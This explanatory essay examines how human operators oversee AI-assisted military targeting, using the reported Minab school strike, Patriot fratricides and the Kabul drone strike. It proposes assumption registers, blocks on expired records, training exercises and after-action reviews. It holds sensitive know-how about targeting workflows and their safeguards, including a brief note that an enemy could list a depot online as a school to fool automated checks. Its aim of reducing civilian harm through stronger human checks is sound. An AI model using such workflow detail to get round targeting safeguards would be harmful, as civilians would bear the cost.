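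These accounts are compatible. Semafor's sources explain how the error got into the target list, and Bloomberg's explain why some staff did not look for it. Palantir may be right that its software worked as the contract required, but the staff may still have believed that the software was checking for such errors when nobody was. Palantir's statement does not settle whether Maven's design encouraged that belief. No public source describes how the Minab entry looked on screen, or whether a ten-year-old record appeared in the same format as a new one.

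CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If senior commanders saw warnings that the data was old, they were not trusting Maven to find the problem when they decided to proceed. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the system where staff develop targets and people who later worked in Maven never saw them. Some of the sources may also be mistaken or protecting themselves. Only the full report could show which explanation is right.

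The evidence that an outdated record led to the strike is strong, because the public images fit what officials have said. Reliance on AI plausibly contributed, but the only sources for this are a few unnamed officials. None of these accounts describes software misidentifying the school as a naval building in an image.

### What an AI mark could have changed

No public source reports whether any item in the Minab file carried an AI mark. A mark reading only "AI-generated" would probably have helped as little as it would on the depot summary, because the mistake was in the building's classification, which came from an older database entry.

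A more detailed mark might have corrected some staff's belief that Maven would catch old data. It could have read, "Ranked by Maven, which has not checked the age of the intelligence. Site last confirmed as military more than ten years ago." An operator who read this would have known that somebody still had to check, but we can't know whether the operator would have read it among a thousand other targets.

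Such marks have become more important since the strike. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, and these functions have already found some anomalies. There is no public data on how many they miss. A target that passes this review should carry a mark listing the sources the software compared and their dates. Otherwise, staff will take the lack of a flag as proof that the record is current.

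### What an expiry date could have changed

The reported warnings suggest that the targeting system already tracked the age of its records in some form, but it seems to have lacked a rule against using expired records to support a strike. An entry in an assumption register might have looked like this.

| Field | Possible entry for the Minab site |
|---|---|
| Statement | The building is still part of the naval base. |
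| Evidence | Satellite image from 2013 |
| Owner | A named DIA analyst |
| Expiry | One year after the last image that an analyst compared with the record |
| Indicators | A new wall, a separate entrance, a sports pitch, a school listed at the address |
| Response | Take the site off the strike list until an analyst has checked current imagery. |

Giving the record an owner might have made the greatest difference. Somebody noted the changes in 2019, but apparently nobody was responsible for passing the remark from one tool to the other. Connected tools could have sent it straight to the owner. An expiry date alone might only have prompted another review that ended without an update, so the owner would also have to confirm or correct the classification before renewing it.

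Software could check for the last indicator in the table. Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for a person to review, and the Pentagon announced a similar project in June. In Minab, the school's business listings might have led such a check to flag the site years before the war. But an enemy could protect a depot by listing it online as a school, so a match should prompt an analyst to review the imagery, not automatically remove the target.

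### What a block could have changed

If CNN's account is accurate, there was a warning, and a senior officer had to approve the target despite it. The warning was stronger than a notice but weaker than a block, because a senior officer could override it. No public information shows whether commanders had to give a reason, or whether they saw a separate warning for each site or approved many sites at once.

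A block that only new evidence could lift would have had a good chance of saving the school. Satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who appeared to be playing in the yard, so an analyst who opened them would probably have stopped the nomination. The building also posed no immediate danger to US forces. The main drawback of waiting would have been the loss of surprise, since Centcom wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. A block would have forced commanders either to find time for the check or to leave the site out of the first attack.

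However, no source gives the number of warnings. If hundreds of old records triggered warnings, a strict block would have removed many real military sites from the first day's list, and commanders would have been tempted to switch the block off. They could have reduced this problem by deciding beforehand which kinds of site always need current imagery, starting with fixed buildings in towns.

The most relevant check, target vetting, is an "optional process" under US doctrine. A commander may order it to have officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this process, according to The Decoder. If it did, the vetting missed the school, and a block that accepted the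 same vetting as proof would have let the nomination through.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost most of their staff, also did not carry out a separate review of the site before the strike. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

### What training could have changed

No public source describes what Centcom's operators had learned about Maven before the war. Their reported belief that it would flag old data is a mistake that training should correct. A trainer could easily test for it by putting a ten-year-old record into a practice target list and seeing who questions it. But the belief may have come from something other than training, such as a feature that worked on other kinds of data or a colleague's remark.

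Training on software cannot replace skill in targeting. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and former head of Project Maven, said targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reported. An operator with little experience of imagery might see the wall and the pitch without realising that the building had become a school.

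If commanders bypassed the warnings, even well-trained operators might not have prevented the strike. An operator can recognise and report an old record, but a senior officer may still approve the target. Commanders would also need exercises in which they decide under time pressure which targets to drop because nobody has checked them.

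## Exercises that train operators to recognise failed assumptions

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened. The crews' training had taught them to carry out procedures and trust the system, but gave them little practice at noticing when it was wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve crews' vigilance after the shootdowns.

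### What the Patriot crews had learned

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise every launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, which makes it closer to an autonomous weapon than to a decision-support system. But Patriot crews, like the operator at the depot, had to notice when the software had misidentified something.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The software carried over an assumption that was less safe for Patriot, which covers lower and more crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake an aircraft for a missile. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army emerged from the war confident in it despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.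 The Army then shortened training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper.

In the first shootdown, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before the system fired. This precaution failed in the second shootdown. Electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, and its seeker picked out the F-18 instead.

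The crews could not recognise a wrong classification or a false track, and in the F-18 case the headquarters did not see that an order to prepare had become an order to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Units had come to treat a successful drill as proof that a crew was ready.

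Hawley sets out three requirements for using such systems prudently. Crews must accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. They need long, hands-on training with "tough cases" that stretch their understanding. And developers must be able to change a design when tests reveal a problem, instead of leaving most evaluation until the system is nearly finished.

The Army changed its training by adding incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In later tests of software upgrades, similar mistakes recurred, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no count of these mistakes, and he is not a neutral witness because he had been making the same argument for 25 years, but the board's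 criticism of the drills supports him.

Better training would not have removed every cause of the Patriot shootdowns. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses them as one of four cases to support a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Another case is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Exercises can also lead people to blame operators for software problems. If most trained operators in a unit miss the same warning sign, the developer should probably change the screen before anyone orders more practice.

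### Why routine work teaches too little

Suppose an assumption fails in 1 percent of cases, and each case is independent of the others. An operator who handles 100 cases has about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of encountering no failures. It takes about 300 cases to have a 95 percent chance of encountering at least one.

An operator who sees one assumption fail also learns to recognise only that kind of failure. If a tool relies on five assumptions and each fails independently in 1 percent of cases, an operator has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing all five kinds of failure in 100 cases. Real failures often cluster, for example during two days of fog, so an operator who was on leave then may have seen none.

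Operators also don't always learn from the failures they encounter. An operator who reports the pipe truck as a launcher learns of the mistake only if somebody later identifies the truck and tells them. Meanwhile, correct outputs keep building trust. The problem was even worse for Patriot crews because so little happened. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant under such conditions. Exercises can show operators failures they would otherwise not see, but hours of passive watching would still be an unreasonable job to give them.

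### Writing an inject

An inject is an event that exercise staff introduce to test how participants respond. The staff should start from an assumption in the register that could change a decision and could plausibly fail. The register entry lists the required response, so the staff know in advance what good performance looks like. If the entry has no indicator, they should find one before writing the inject, because operators who have no way to notice a failure will learn only that the software is sometimes wrong.

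The next step is to make the assumption false, preferably by changing the situation rather than the software. Staff who want the classifier to mistake a pipe truck for a launcher should film pipe trucks and run the video through the version the unit uses. An error typed in by hand may look nothing like a real one, and may teach operators to distrust the model in conditions where it works well.

The indicator should appear where it would in real work and be no easier to notice. For example, three buses in the corner of a video could indicate that civilians have returned to the area, but a message saying so would give away the answer. Operators also need other work during the exercise, because someone watching a single screen may pass and still miss the same sign on a busy night. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, reports that people become complacent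 about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention.

The system should be right in most of the cases, including some that look suspicious. Otherwise, operators can score well by rejecting anything unusual. Staff should also change the place, time and indicator between sessions, or operators will memorise the scenario and handle the tough cases by rote.

Feedback should come soon after each block of cases, while operators still remember what they saw and why they made their decisions. It should cover what was true, where the indicator appeared and what the register required them to do.

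Practice targets have to stay on a separate training system, because a fake target in the live database would do more harm than any lesson could justify.

Commanders should take part too. The F-18 was lost because headquarters and the batteries understood the same order differently, which no exercise for individual operators would have exposed. If CNN's account of Minab is right, officers with more authority than the operators bypassed the warnings. An exercise can give a commander 100 target nominations, enough staff to check 60 before the deadline, and a superior who keeps asking for the full list.

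### A worked scenario

The register entry for the main road records the assumption that about one vehicle in five is military. The staff make this assumption false by bringing civilian traffic back, while the classifier's detection rate stays at 90 percent and its false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

The exercise has two versions of the scenario. In the version where the assumption fails, a bridge reopens and civilian traffic surges. In the version where it holds, the bridge also reopens, but most of the extra flags come from a military convoy.

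| Vehicles per hour | At the start | Failed version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Civilian | 160 | 760 | 220 |
| Correct flags | 36 | 36 | 63 |
| Wrong flags | 8 | 38 | 11 |
| Share of vehicles flagged | 22% | 9% | 26% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 49% | 85% |

Flags rise from 44 to 74 an hour in both versions, so an operator who watches only that number will see the same apparent build-up of enemy forces. But in the failed version, no military vehicles have been added and half of the flags are wrong.

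The session runs for 90 minutes. At 30 minutes, an engineers' report mentioning the bridge arrives among about 20 routine messages. At 45 minutes, the traffic builds up. In the version where the assumption fails, the raw video shows buses and produce trucks, and the classifier now flags fewer than one vehicle in ten. The version where the assumption holds also includes two buses, so operators cannot identify the version from a bus alone. At 55 minutes, a staff officer asks whether the enemy is reinforcing.

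In the version where the assumption has failed, the operator should follow the response in the register entry and stop treating flags as evidence. For every ten minutes of delay, the operator accepts about 12 more flags as evidence, six of them wrong. In the version where the assumption holds, the operator should keep using the flags, because stopping would mean ignoring 63 correct detections an hour.

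A well-designed screen would warn the operator when the share of flagged vehicles fell below one in ten. The staff should switch this warning off in half the runs to see whether operators notice the traffic without it. If they notice only with the warning, the unit learns how much it depends on software that can also fail.

Afterwards, the staff replay the video with every vehicle correctly labelled and ask each operator when the traffic first looked wrong. In a later session, they can break the same assumption in a different way. For example, no buses appear but nearly all the military vehicles leave overnight, so the flags fall to about ten an hour, eight of them wrong.

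### Warnings compared with experience of failure

Telling operators that software can fail is easy, but a small experiment suggests that it is much less effective than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. A software aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and proposed a repair. All the students first practised finding and repairing faults by hand.

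During training with the aid, all the students were told that it might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it missed two of the ten practice faults. After each of three 20-minute blocks, the experimenter gave all the students feedback on the faults they had detected.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly but missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent also missed it, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail. The second group also looked up more readings in the two minutes before a fault, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

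When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22 percent of the warned group and 18 percent of the experienced group also missed it. The warned group had learned almost as much from a single real failure as the experienced group had learned from training. In targeting, people might die in that first failure, so it is better for operators to first experience one in an exercise.

The experience did not help students with a different kind of failure. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who did not follow the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 percent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who did. About one in five of those who followed it had looked up everything they needed to disprove it.

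Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite design. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing.

Exercises therefore need to cover each thing the software does. Operators who have practised spotting launchers that the classifier missed may still accept a pipe truck that it wrongly flags as a launcher. They also need separate practice with old database entries, incomplete summaries and harm estimates that omit a group of people. Some students had the right readings and still chose the wrong repair, so staff should ask operators what a piece of evidence means, as well as whether they opened it.

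The groups were tiny, and the percentages for the first miss correspond to about 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. The test was on the same day as the training with the aid, so it did not measure how long the effect lasts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. This is compatible with the experiment, in which training greatly reduced one kind of error soon afterwards but did not eliminate it. Even a unit that trains well therefore still needs blocks on expired records.

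### Teaching people where a model fails

More ambitious training teaches people to recognise the cases that a particular model gets wrong. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a way to choose the examples for such training.

One training method assumes that people facing a new case recall similar examples from training and do what worked there, or fall back on old habits if nothing similar comes to mind. An algorithm searches past cases for the example that would prevent the most errors by such a person, adds it to the training and repeats the search. It also works out how widely to apply what each example teaches, and marks the limit with two contrasting cases, one just inside and one just outside. For a truck classifier, these might be a launcher and a pipe truck that look almost the same from above.

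In simulations with artificial learners, the algorithm worked much better when it had data on the learners' own mistakes. After 30 examples, learners were about 6 percentage points less accurate than an ideal decision-maker when the algorithm had this data. Without it, the gap was about 13 points, not much better than the 17 points without teaching. Exercise staff should therefore test operators on raw video, without the software, before choosing injects, because an operator who can already identify pipe trucks needs different lessons from one who cannot.

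Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on online workers answering questions about passages from Wikipedia. The workers could answer themselves or press a button to let an AI answer. The AI was simulated, and it was always right on some of its 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers studied nine examples. For each, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at the contrasting cases and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. They then answered 15 test questions without seeing the AI's answers. Another 50 workers were not taught but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

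The scores below measure how closely an answer matched the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Score | No teaching | All taught workers | Taught, right rules | Taught, wrong rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 57.6 | 58.2 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 57.6 | 67.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Questions they gave to the AI | 57.8 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.0 |

Teaching made almost no difference overall. The taught workers did better on the questions they answered themselves but worse on those they gave to the AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the taught workers, because the other group could see the AI's answers. A third group of 50, taught with examples from an older selection method and without the contrasting cases, scored 52.9 overall.

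Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians, or unrelated to the topic. Workers with the right rules scored about nine points higher than the rest, even though they often ignored those rules. They may have scored higher because they were more careful people.

Given this result, exercise staff can take the easy precaution of reading each operator's rule and correcting it before the test. A rule such as "the model is bad with trucks" is less useful, and perhaps more dangerous, than "the model confuses launch tubes with pipe".

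Another solution is to give people the rules in words. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which an algorithm finds groups of cases where people should change how much they rely on the AI, a language model describes each group, and a training session teaches the descriptions. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues report that this can make people working with AI more accurate at detecting objects and answering questions. Because a language model writes the rules, someone who knows the sensor and the area would have to check them before a unit taught them.

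The students and online workers were not soldiers in combat, and the West Point experiment could not show whether training caused the cadets' better results. Classifiers used in a real headquarters also fail less predictably than an AI that is always wrong about certain topics.

### Should operators help train the system?

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who work with opaque AI systems in war should think of themselves as handlers, like the soldiers who work with combat dogs. Handlers would take part in the system's training instead of receiving a finished product. They would see the training data and the system's mistakes, and try to trick or break it. After a deployment, they would help technicians find out what went wrong.

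Dog handlers learn when a dog is likely to misbehave, even though they cannot explain what happens in its brain. Wood thinks that familiarity with an AI system can give operators a similar intuition, and that this matters more than a technical explanation of each output. Training also shapes how an animal carries out a command. A hunting retriever told to fetch will run straight for the object, while a guide dog will first make sure that its owner is safe. Someone who had watched developers train the depot's truck model would at least know that its training data covered only desert.

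Wood points out that an error in networked software, unlike a dog's mistake, can spread to many weapons at once, and that its causes include bad data and enemy interference rather than fear or excitement. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

The analogy with dog handling is weakest when it comes to recognising failure. An agitated dog usually shows it, and its handler learns to read the signs. A classifier can give a pipe truck the same high score as a launcher, so operators have to look for useful signs mostly outside the software, in the fields and at the depot gate. Handlers also find out quickly when a dog has made a mistake, whereas a targeting operator may never learn what was in the building. Without that feedback, an operator's gut feeling may be only a habit. Wood recommends using gut feelings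 as a quick check when there is no time for others, but this seems safe only if exercises have tested them against known answers.

A dog also remains the same animal from week to week, whereas some military models can now change within days, so an operator's feel for one version may be wrong for the next. The advice to regard the software as a collaborator might increase trust in it, and too much trust was part of the problem with Patriot.

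Wood's proposal is an untested sketch. Its most useful part is the time handlers spend trying to break the system. Most of Maven's users could never take part in its training, but a unit could send two or three experienced operators to the developer's tests at the edge of the intended conditions. Exercise staff could then turn the real failures those operators saw into injects for everyone else. After each model update, the staff should rerun old injects to see which failures remain.

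### Scoring skill and distrust separately

Suppose a test has 40 short cases. In 10 of them an assumption has failed and the operator should reject the output, and in the other 30 the output is sound. The percentage of correct decisions is a poor score, because an operator who accepts every output is right 75 percent of the time without catching any failures. The number of failures caught is no better, because an operator who rejects every output catches all 10.

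Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists use to study perception, separates an operator's skill from a general readiness to reject. The theory treats each case as producing some impression that something is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for failed cases, but the two kinds overlap. The operator rejects every case in which the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also rejects more sound cases. Skill is the distance between the average impressions of failed and sound cases, which the theory calls d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

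d′ = z(share of failed cases rejected) − z(share of sound cases rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent gives 0, 70 percent gives 0.524 and 20 percent gives −0.842. An operator who rejects 7 of the 10 failed cases and 6 of the 30 sound ones therefore has a d′ of 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37. An operator who cannot tell failed cases from sound ones has a d′ of 0.

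| Result | Failures caught, of 10 | Sound cases rejected, of 30 | Correct decisions, of 40 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 7 | 6 | 31 | 1.37 |
| After, with more skill | 9 | 6 | 33 | 2.12 |
| After, with more distrust | 9 | 15 | 24 | 1.28 |

In the last row, the operator has learned to distrust the software but not to tell when it is wrong. A commander couldn't see this from the number of failures caught alone, because it is nine in both results after the exercise.

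Failures are rare in real work, so a distrustful operator stops many more sound outputs than failures. Suppose 1,000 nominations contain 10 failures. An operator who rejects 20 percent of the sound nominations will stop 198 of them, and one who rejects half will stop 495, each of which somebody has to check again. The d′ score does not show where the threshold for rejection should be. A unit may accept many false rejections for a building in a town, where a mistake could kill children, and far fewer when a truck may be about to fire on the unit's own troops.

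If an assumption fails in a quarter of the cases in a test, operators may come to expect failures and suspect them more readily than they later do at work. A realistic failure rate would avoid this, but at 1 percent the staff would need 1,000 cases to include 10 failures. They could instead teach with frequent failures and occasionally run a long session with only one or two.

Operators should also write down which assumption failed and how they knew. Rejecting the pipe truck because "the image looked strange" should count for less than rejecting it because the tubes had couplings.

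### How little ten cases can show

With only 10 failed cases, an operator's score is very uncertain. One who catches 7 might catch anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent in a much longer test. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 0.4 to 2.3 for the d′ of 1.37 and about 0.9 to 3.3 for the d′ of 2.12, so the improvement in the table could easily be luck. If an operator catches all 10, the formula gives an infinite score, so statisticians commonly add half a case to each count and a whole case to each total before calculating every operator's d′.

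Ten times as many cases would narrow the range to about a third of its width. At four minutes each, 400 cases would take about 27 hours, which could be spread over ten monthly sessions, although the operator's skill may change in the meantime. The staff can learn about the course more quickly than about any one operator. If 20 operators each face 10 failures, the staff can examine 200 decisions and see which injects most people miss. These decisions are not fully independent, because one badly made video will mislead everyone.

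A single 40-case test should therefore not determine whether someone is fit for the job. A pass mark would also give units a reason to rehearse the test itself, as the Patriot units did with their drills.

### Failures that nobody rehearsed

Operators will eventually meet a failure that no exercise has covered, and there is little evidence that training on other failures prepares them for it. The students who had practised with missed alarms did no better when the diagnosis was wrong. The online workers' nine examples covered nine of the AI's 11 topics. On the other two, taught workers scored 70.9 and untaught workers 72.9, each plus or minus about 10 points, so the teaching had no visible benefit. Patriot crews also made mistakes when tests departed from the script.

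A unit can measure this directly by using rehearsed kinds of failure in five of the ten failed cases and new kinds in the other five. Because each operator sees so few cases, the unit should compare the totals for all its operators. If they catch 80 of 100 rehearsed failures but only 40 of 100 new ones, they have mostly learned particular scenarios. The staff then need more varied injects, and the unit should rely less on operators to catch whatever the register omits.

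Some of the new failures should not match any entry in the register. The operator cannot name the broken assumption in advance, but can still notice that two pieces of evidence do not fit together, stop the nomination and ask for another source. Exercise staff should give full credit for stopping on those grounds, even when the output later proves to be right, because an operator who loses points for a reasonable doubt will be slower to raise the next one.

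The unit should repeat the test after a few months with different cases, because neither experiment can show how often operators need a refresher.

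## Lessons-learned sessions after operations and exercises

An operator who stops a bad nomination learns something about the software, but the rest of the unit learns it only if somebody passes it on. In an after-action review, the people involved in an event work out what happened and what to change. The review is worth the time only if it leads to a change in a screen, register entry or exercise. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) notes that the ICRC has recommended such reviews for military AI, along with re-testing or suspending a system when concerns arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

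### A near miss in a farmyard

Suppose the model that flagged the truck at the depot flags another in September, in a farmyard outside the river town. The register already lists irrigation pipe as a possible explanation for the tubes on such trucks, and requires a second view before anyone nominates the site.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:10 | The model flags the truck as a rocket launcher |
| 16:25 | An analyst looks at one frame and agrees |
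| 16:40 | The operator's screen shows the register warning and asks for a second view |
| 17:05 | The operator attaches another image from the same drone, and the warning clears |
| 17:30 | The commander reads "launcher confirmed by second view" and approves a strike |
| 17:52 | The drone's pilot sees two men lift a tube off the truck by hand, and the commander calls off the strike |

Nobody is hurt, and a busy unit might simply move on to the next target. This one holds a review the next morning.

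### From saved records to a tested change

Someone who had no part in the decision should save read-only copies of the provenance record, the override log, the raw video and the messages before anyone tidies them, and note which version of the model was running. This has to happen within hours, because the developer may replace the model within days, and an analyst who corrects the target record may overwrite the entry that misled everyone. The analyst should still correct the live record at once, since another team may be using it.

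The reviewers then work out what each person saw at the time. They replay the screens in order and ask each person separately what they believed at each point. The analyst saw a frame already labeled "launcher". The operator saw two images taken from the same height and angle. The commander saw only a summary without images, in which "second view attached" had become "confirmed by second view".

Next, the reviewers identify the assumption that failed and the available indicators. The unit had wrongly assumed that the tubes were launch tubes, and that a second view would be different enough to contradict the first. The raw video showed an indicator, a line of pipe along a ditch 150 metres from the yard. The register listed only "pipe stacked beside the fields in spring", and nobody had told its owner that farmers move the pipe again before the autumn sowing.

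The reviewers also have to ask whether people missed the indicator or somebody overruled it, because the remedies differ. If an operator noticed the pipe and a superior insisted on going ahead, more practice at spotting pipe would achieve nothing, and the unit should consider a block. In this case everyone missed it because the software had cropped the image tightly around the truck, cutting out the ditch. The reviewers can check whether the operator was unusually careless by giving the same file to five other operators who don't know the case. If four of them also pass the truck, retraining one person will not help.

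Each change needs one owner and a date. "Remind operators to be careful" does not count as a change, because nobody can check whether it has happened. Here the head of the imagery section agrees to amend the register entry by Friday, and the integrator agrees to widen the cropped image within two weeks.

Finally, exercise staff turn the case into an inject (a scripted exercise event) in which a truck carrying pipe appears among autumn fields. The review stays open until operators can tell the truck from a launcher. If they still can't, the owner has to try a different fix.

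| Field | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The tubes on the truck are launch tubes. | Unchanged |
| Evidence | The developer's tests on desert imagery | The same tests, plus a check of the last 40 flagged trucks, 9 of which carried pipe |
| Owner | Head of the imagery section | Unchanged |
| Expiry | 31 October | 15 October, or earlier if the developer replaces the model |
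| Indicators | Pipe stacked beside the fields in spring | Pipe beside fields or ditches in any season; people lifting a tube by hand; couplings at the tube ends |
| Response | Get a second view before nominating the site. | Get a view that shows the tube ends and the ground within 200 metres, and record what it shows. If there is none, do not nominate the site. |

The old response failed because an operator could follow it without learning anything new. Other entries may have the same weakness, so the owner should search the register for "second view" before closing the review. The owner should also keep the entry short by removing indicators that have proved useless.

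### Near misses and correct rejections

A unit that reviews only wrong strikes has few cases to learn from. If checks after nomination stop 95 percent of bad target nominations, there will be 19 stopped nominations for every wrong strike, and reviewing any of the 19 could expose the false assumption before it leads to a death.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military almost boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. No casualty record would include this near miss, although boarding the ship could have caused a serious dispute with China.

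Correct rejections are even easier to overlook. An operator who rejects a nomination may have noticed an indicator that nobody has written down, such as a guard waving farm traffic through the depot gate. Some rejections are mistaken, and a unit that leaves a truck alone may never find out that the truck was a launcher. Analysts should therefore follow up a sample of rejected nominations.

Reviewers also need ordinary cases for comparison. Suppose that in eight out of ten near misses, analysts had looked at only one frame. Hasty checking would seem to be the cause, but if analysts had also looked at only one frame in 80 percent of sound nominations, reviewers would have to look for another explanation.

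People report near misses only if reporting is quick and safe. A form with three questions is enough to start with: what the software's output was, what turned out to be true, and how the mistake was noticed. The form should go to somebody outside the reporter's chain of command, who later tells the reporter what changed. Commanders can promise not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly, while excluding deliberate or reckless acts. They should not assume that a rise in reports means safety has declined, because it may only mean that more people are reporting.

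### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including the aid worker Zamarai Ahmadi and seven children. Roque reports in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that a strike cell in Qatar had wrongly identified Ahmadi as a potential threat and followed him as he drove. According to The Post Millennial, US forces believed that his white Toyota Corolla was the car described in intelligence about an imminent attack. A suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and 169 Afghans at the airport a few days before the strike.

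Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the review, which included interviews with 29 people. He attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", Axios reported in *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Roque reports that Said found the interpretation of the intelligence flawed. Once the crew thought they had found the attacker's car, an aid worker's errands could look like preparations for an attack. The accounts of the review do not attribute the strike to software, but a model's wrong label on a car could mislead a crew in the same way.

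Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. The people carrying out the strike had apparently not noticed it. Hindsight makes it hard to judge how visible the children were, because a reviewer who knows that seven children died will search the video for them, while the crew was searching for a bomber. Showing the video to crews who do not know the outcome would give a fairer estimate.

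Reviewers can also be too forgiving. According to TribLive, Said argued that the strike had to be seen in context because forces under stress were receiving a flood of information about threats. That helps explain the mistake, but stress and too much information are normal in war, so a procedure that fails under them needs to change.

Said recommended doing more to prevent confirmation bias, according to The Post Millennial. As reported, his recommendation does not include a specific change that anyone could test. A more specific version might require one member of the strike cell to argue that the driver is innocent, name an officer to introduce the role by a set date, and measure in an exercise whether crews with this role stop more wrong strikes. Said may have been more specific in the full report, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone carried out his recommendations.

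Secrecy also stops lessons from reaching other units. A command could avoid much of this by removing the places, sources and sensor details from a review and circulating the rest. A crew does not need secret intelligence to learn, for example, that a description of a common car will fit many innocent drivers.

Said found no misconduct or negligence, recommended no disciplinary action and left decisions about discipline to commanders, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. This restraint may help learning, because people who expect punishment will say less about what they saw. But a finding that nobody broke the law can also suggest that nothing needs fixing. A military can reduce this conflict by separating the learning review from any disciplinary or criminal inquiry and using the same saved records for both.

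### The US civilian-harm programme

In January 2022, after years of high-profile civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to turn lessons learned into permanent changes. The Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that August, with 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. A fiscal 2023 law also required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Earlier legislation required the Pentagon's policy on civilian casualties to provide for developing and sharing lessons learned.

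The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. It had hired specialists, issued policies and begun to include civilian harm in training and exercises. A data platform for civilian-harm work was due to start operating that October.

The programme already had problems. Fifteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people. The steering committee did not assign the offices primarily responsible for the plan's 133 actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out. Until then, the actions were easy to postpone because no office had primary responsibility for them.

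In February 2025, under the new administration, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Army secretary each proposed major changes. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision on these proposals, but the department had stopped funding the data platform, ended the committee's meetings and lost or reassigned many of the staff. In May 2025 it had also asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

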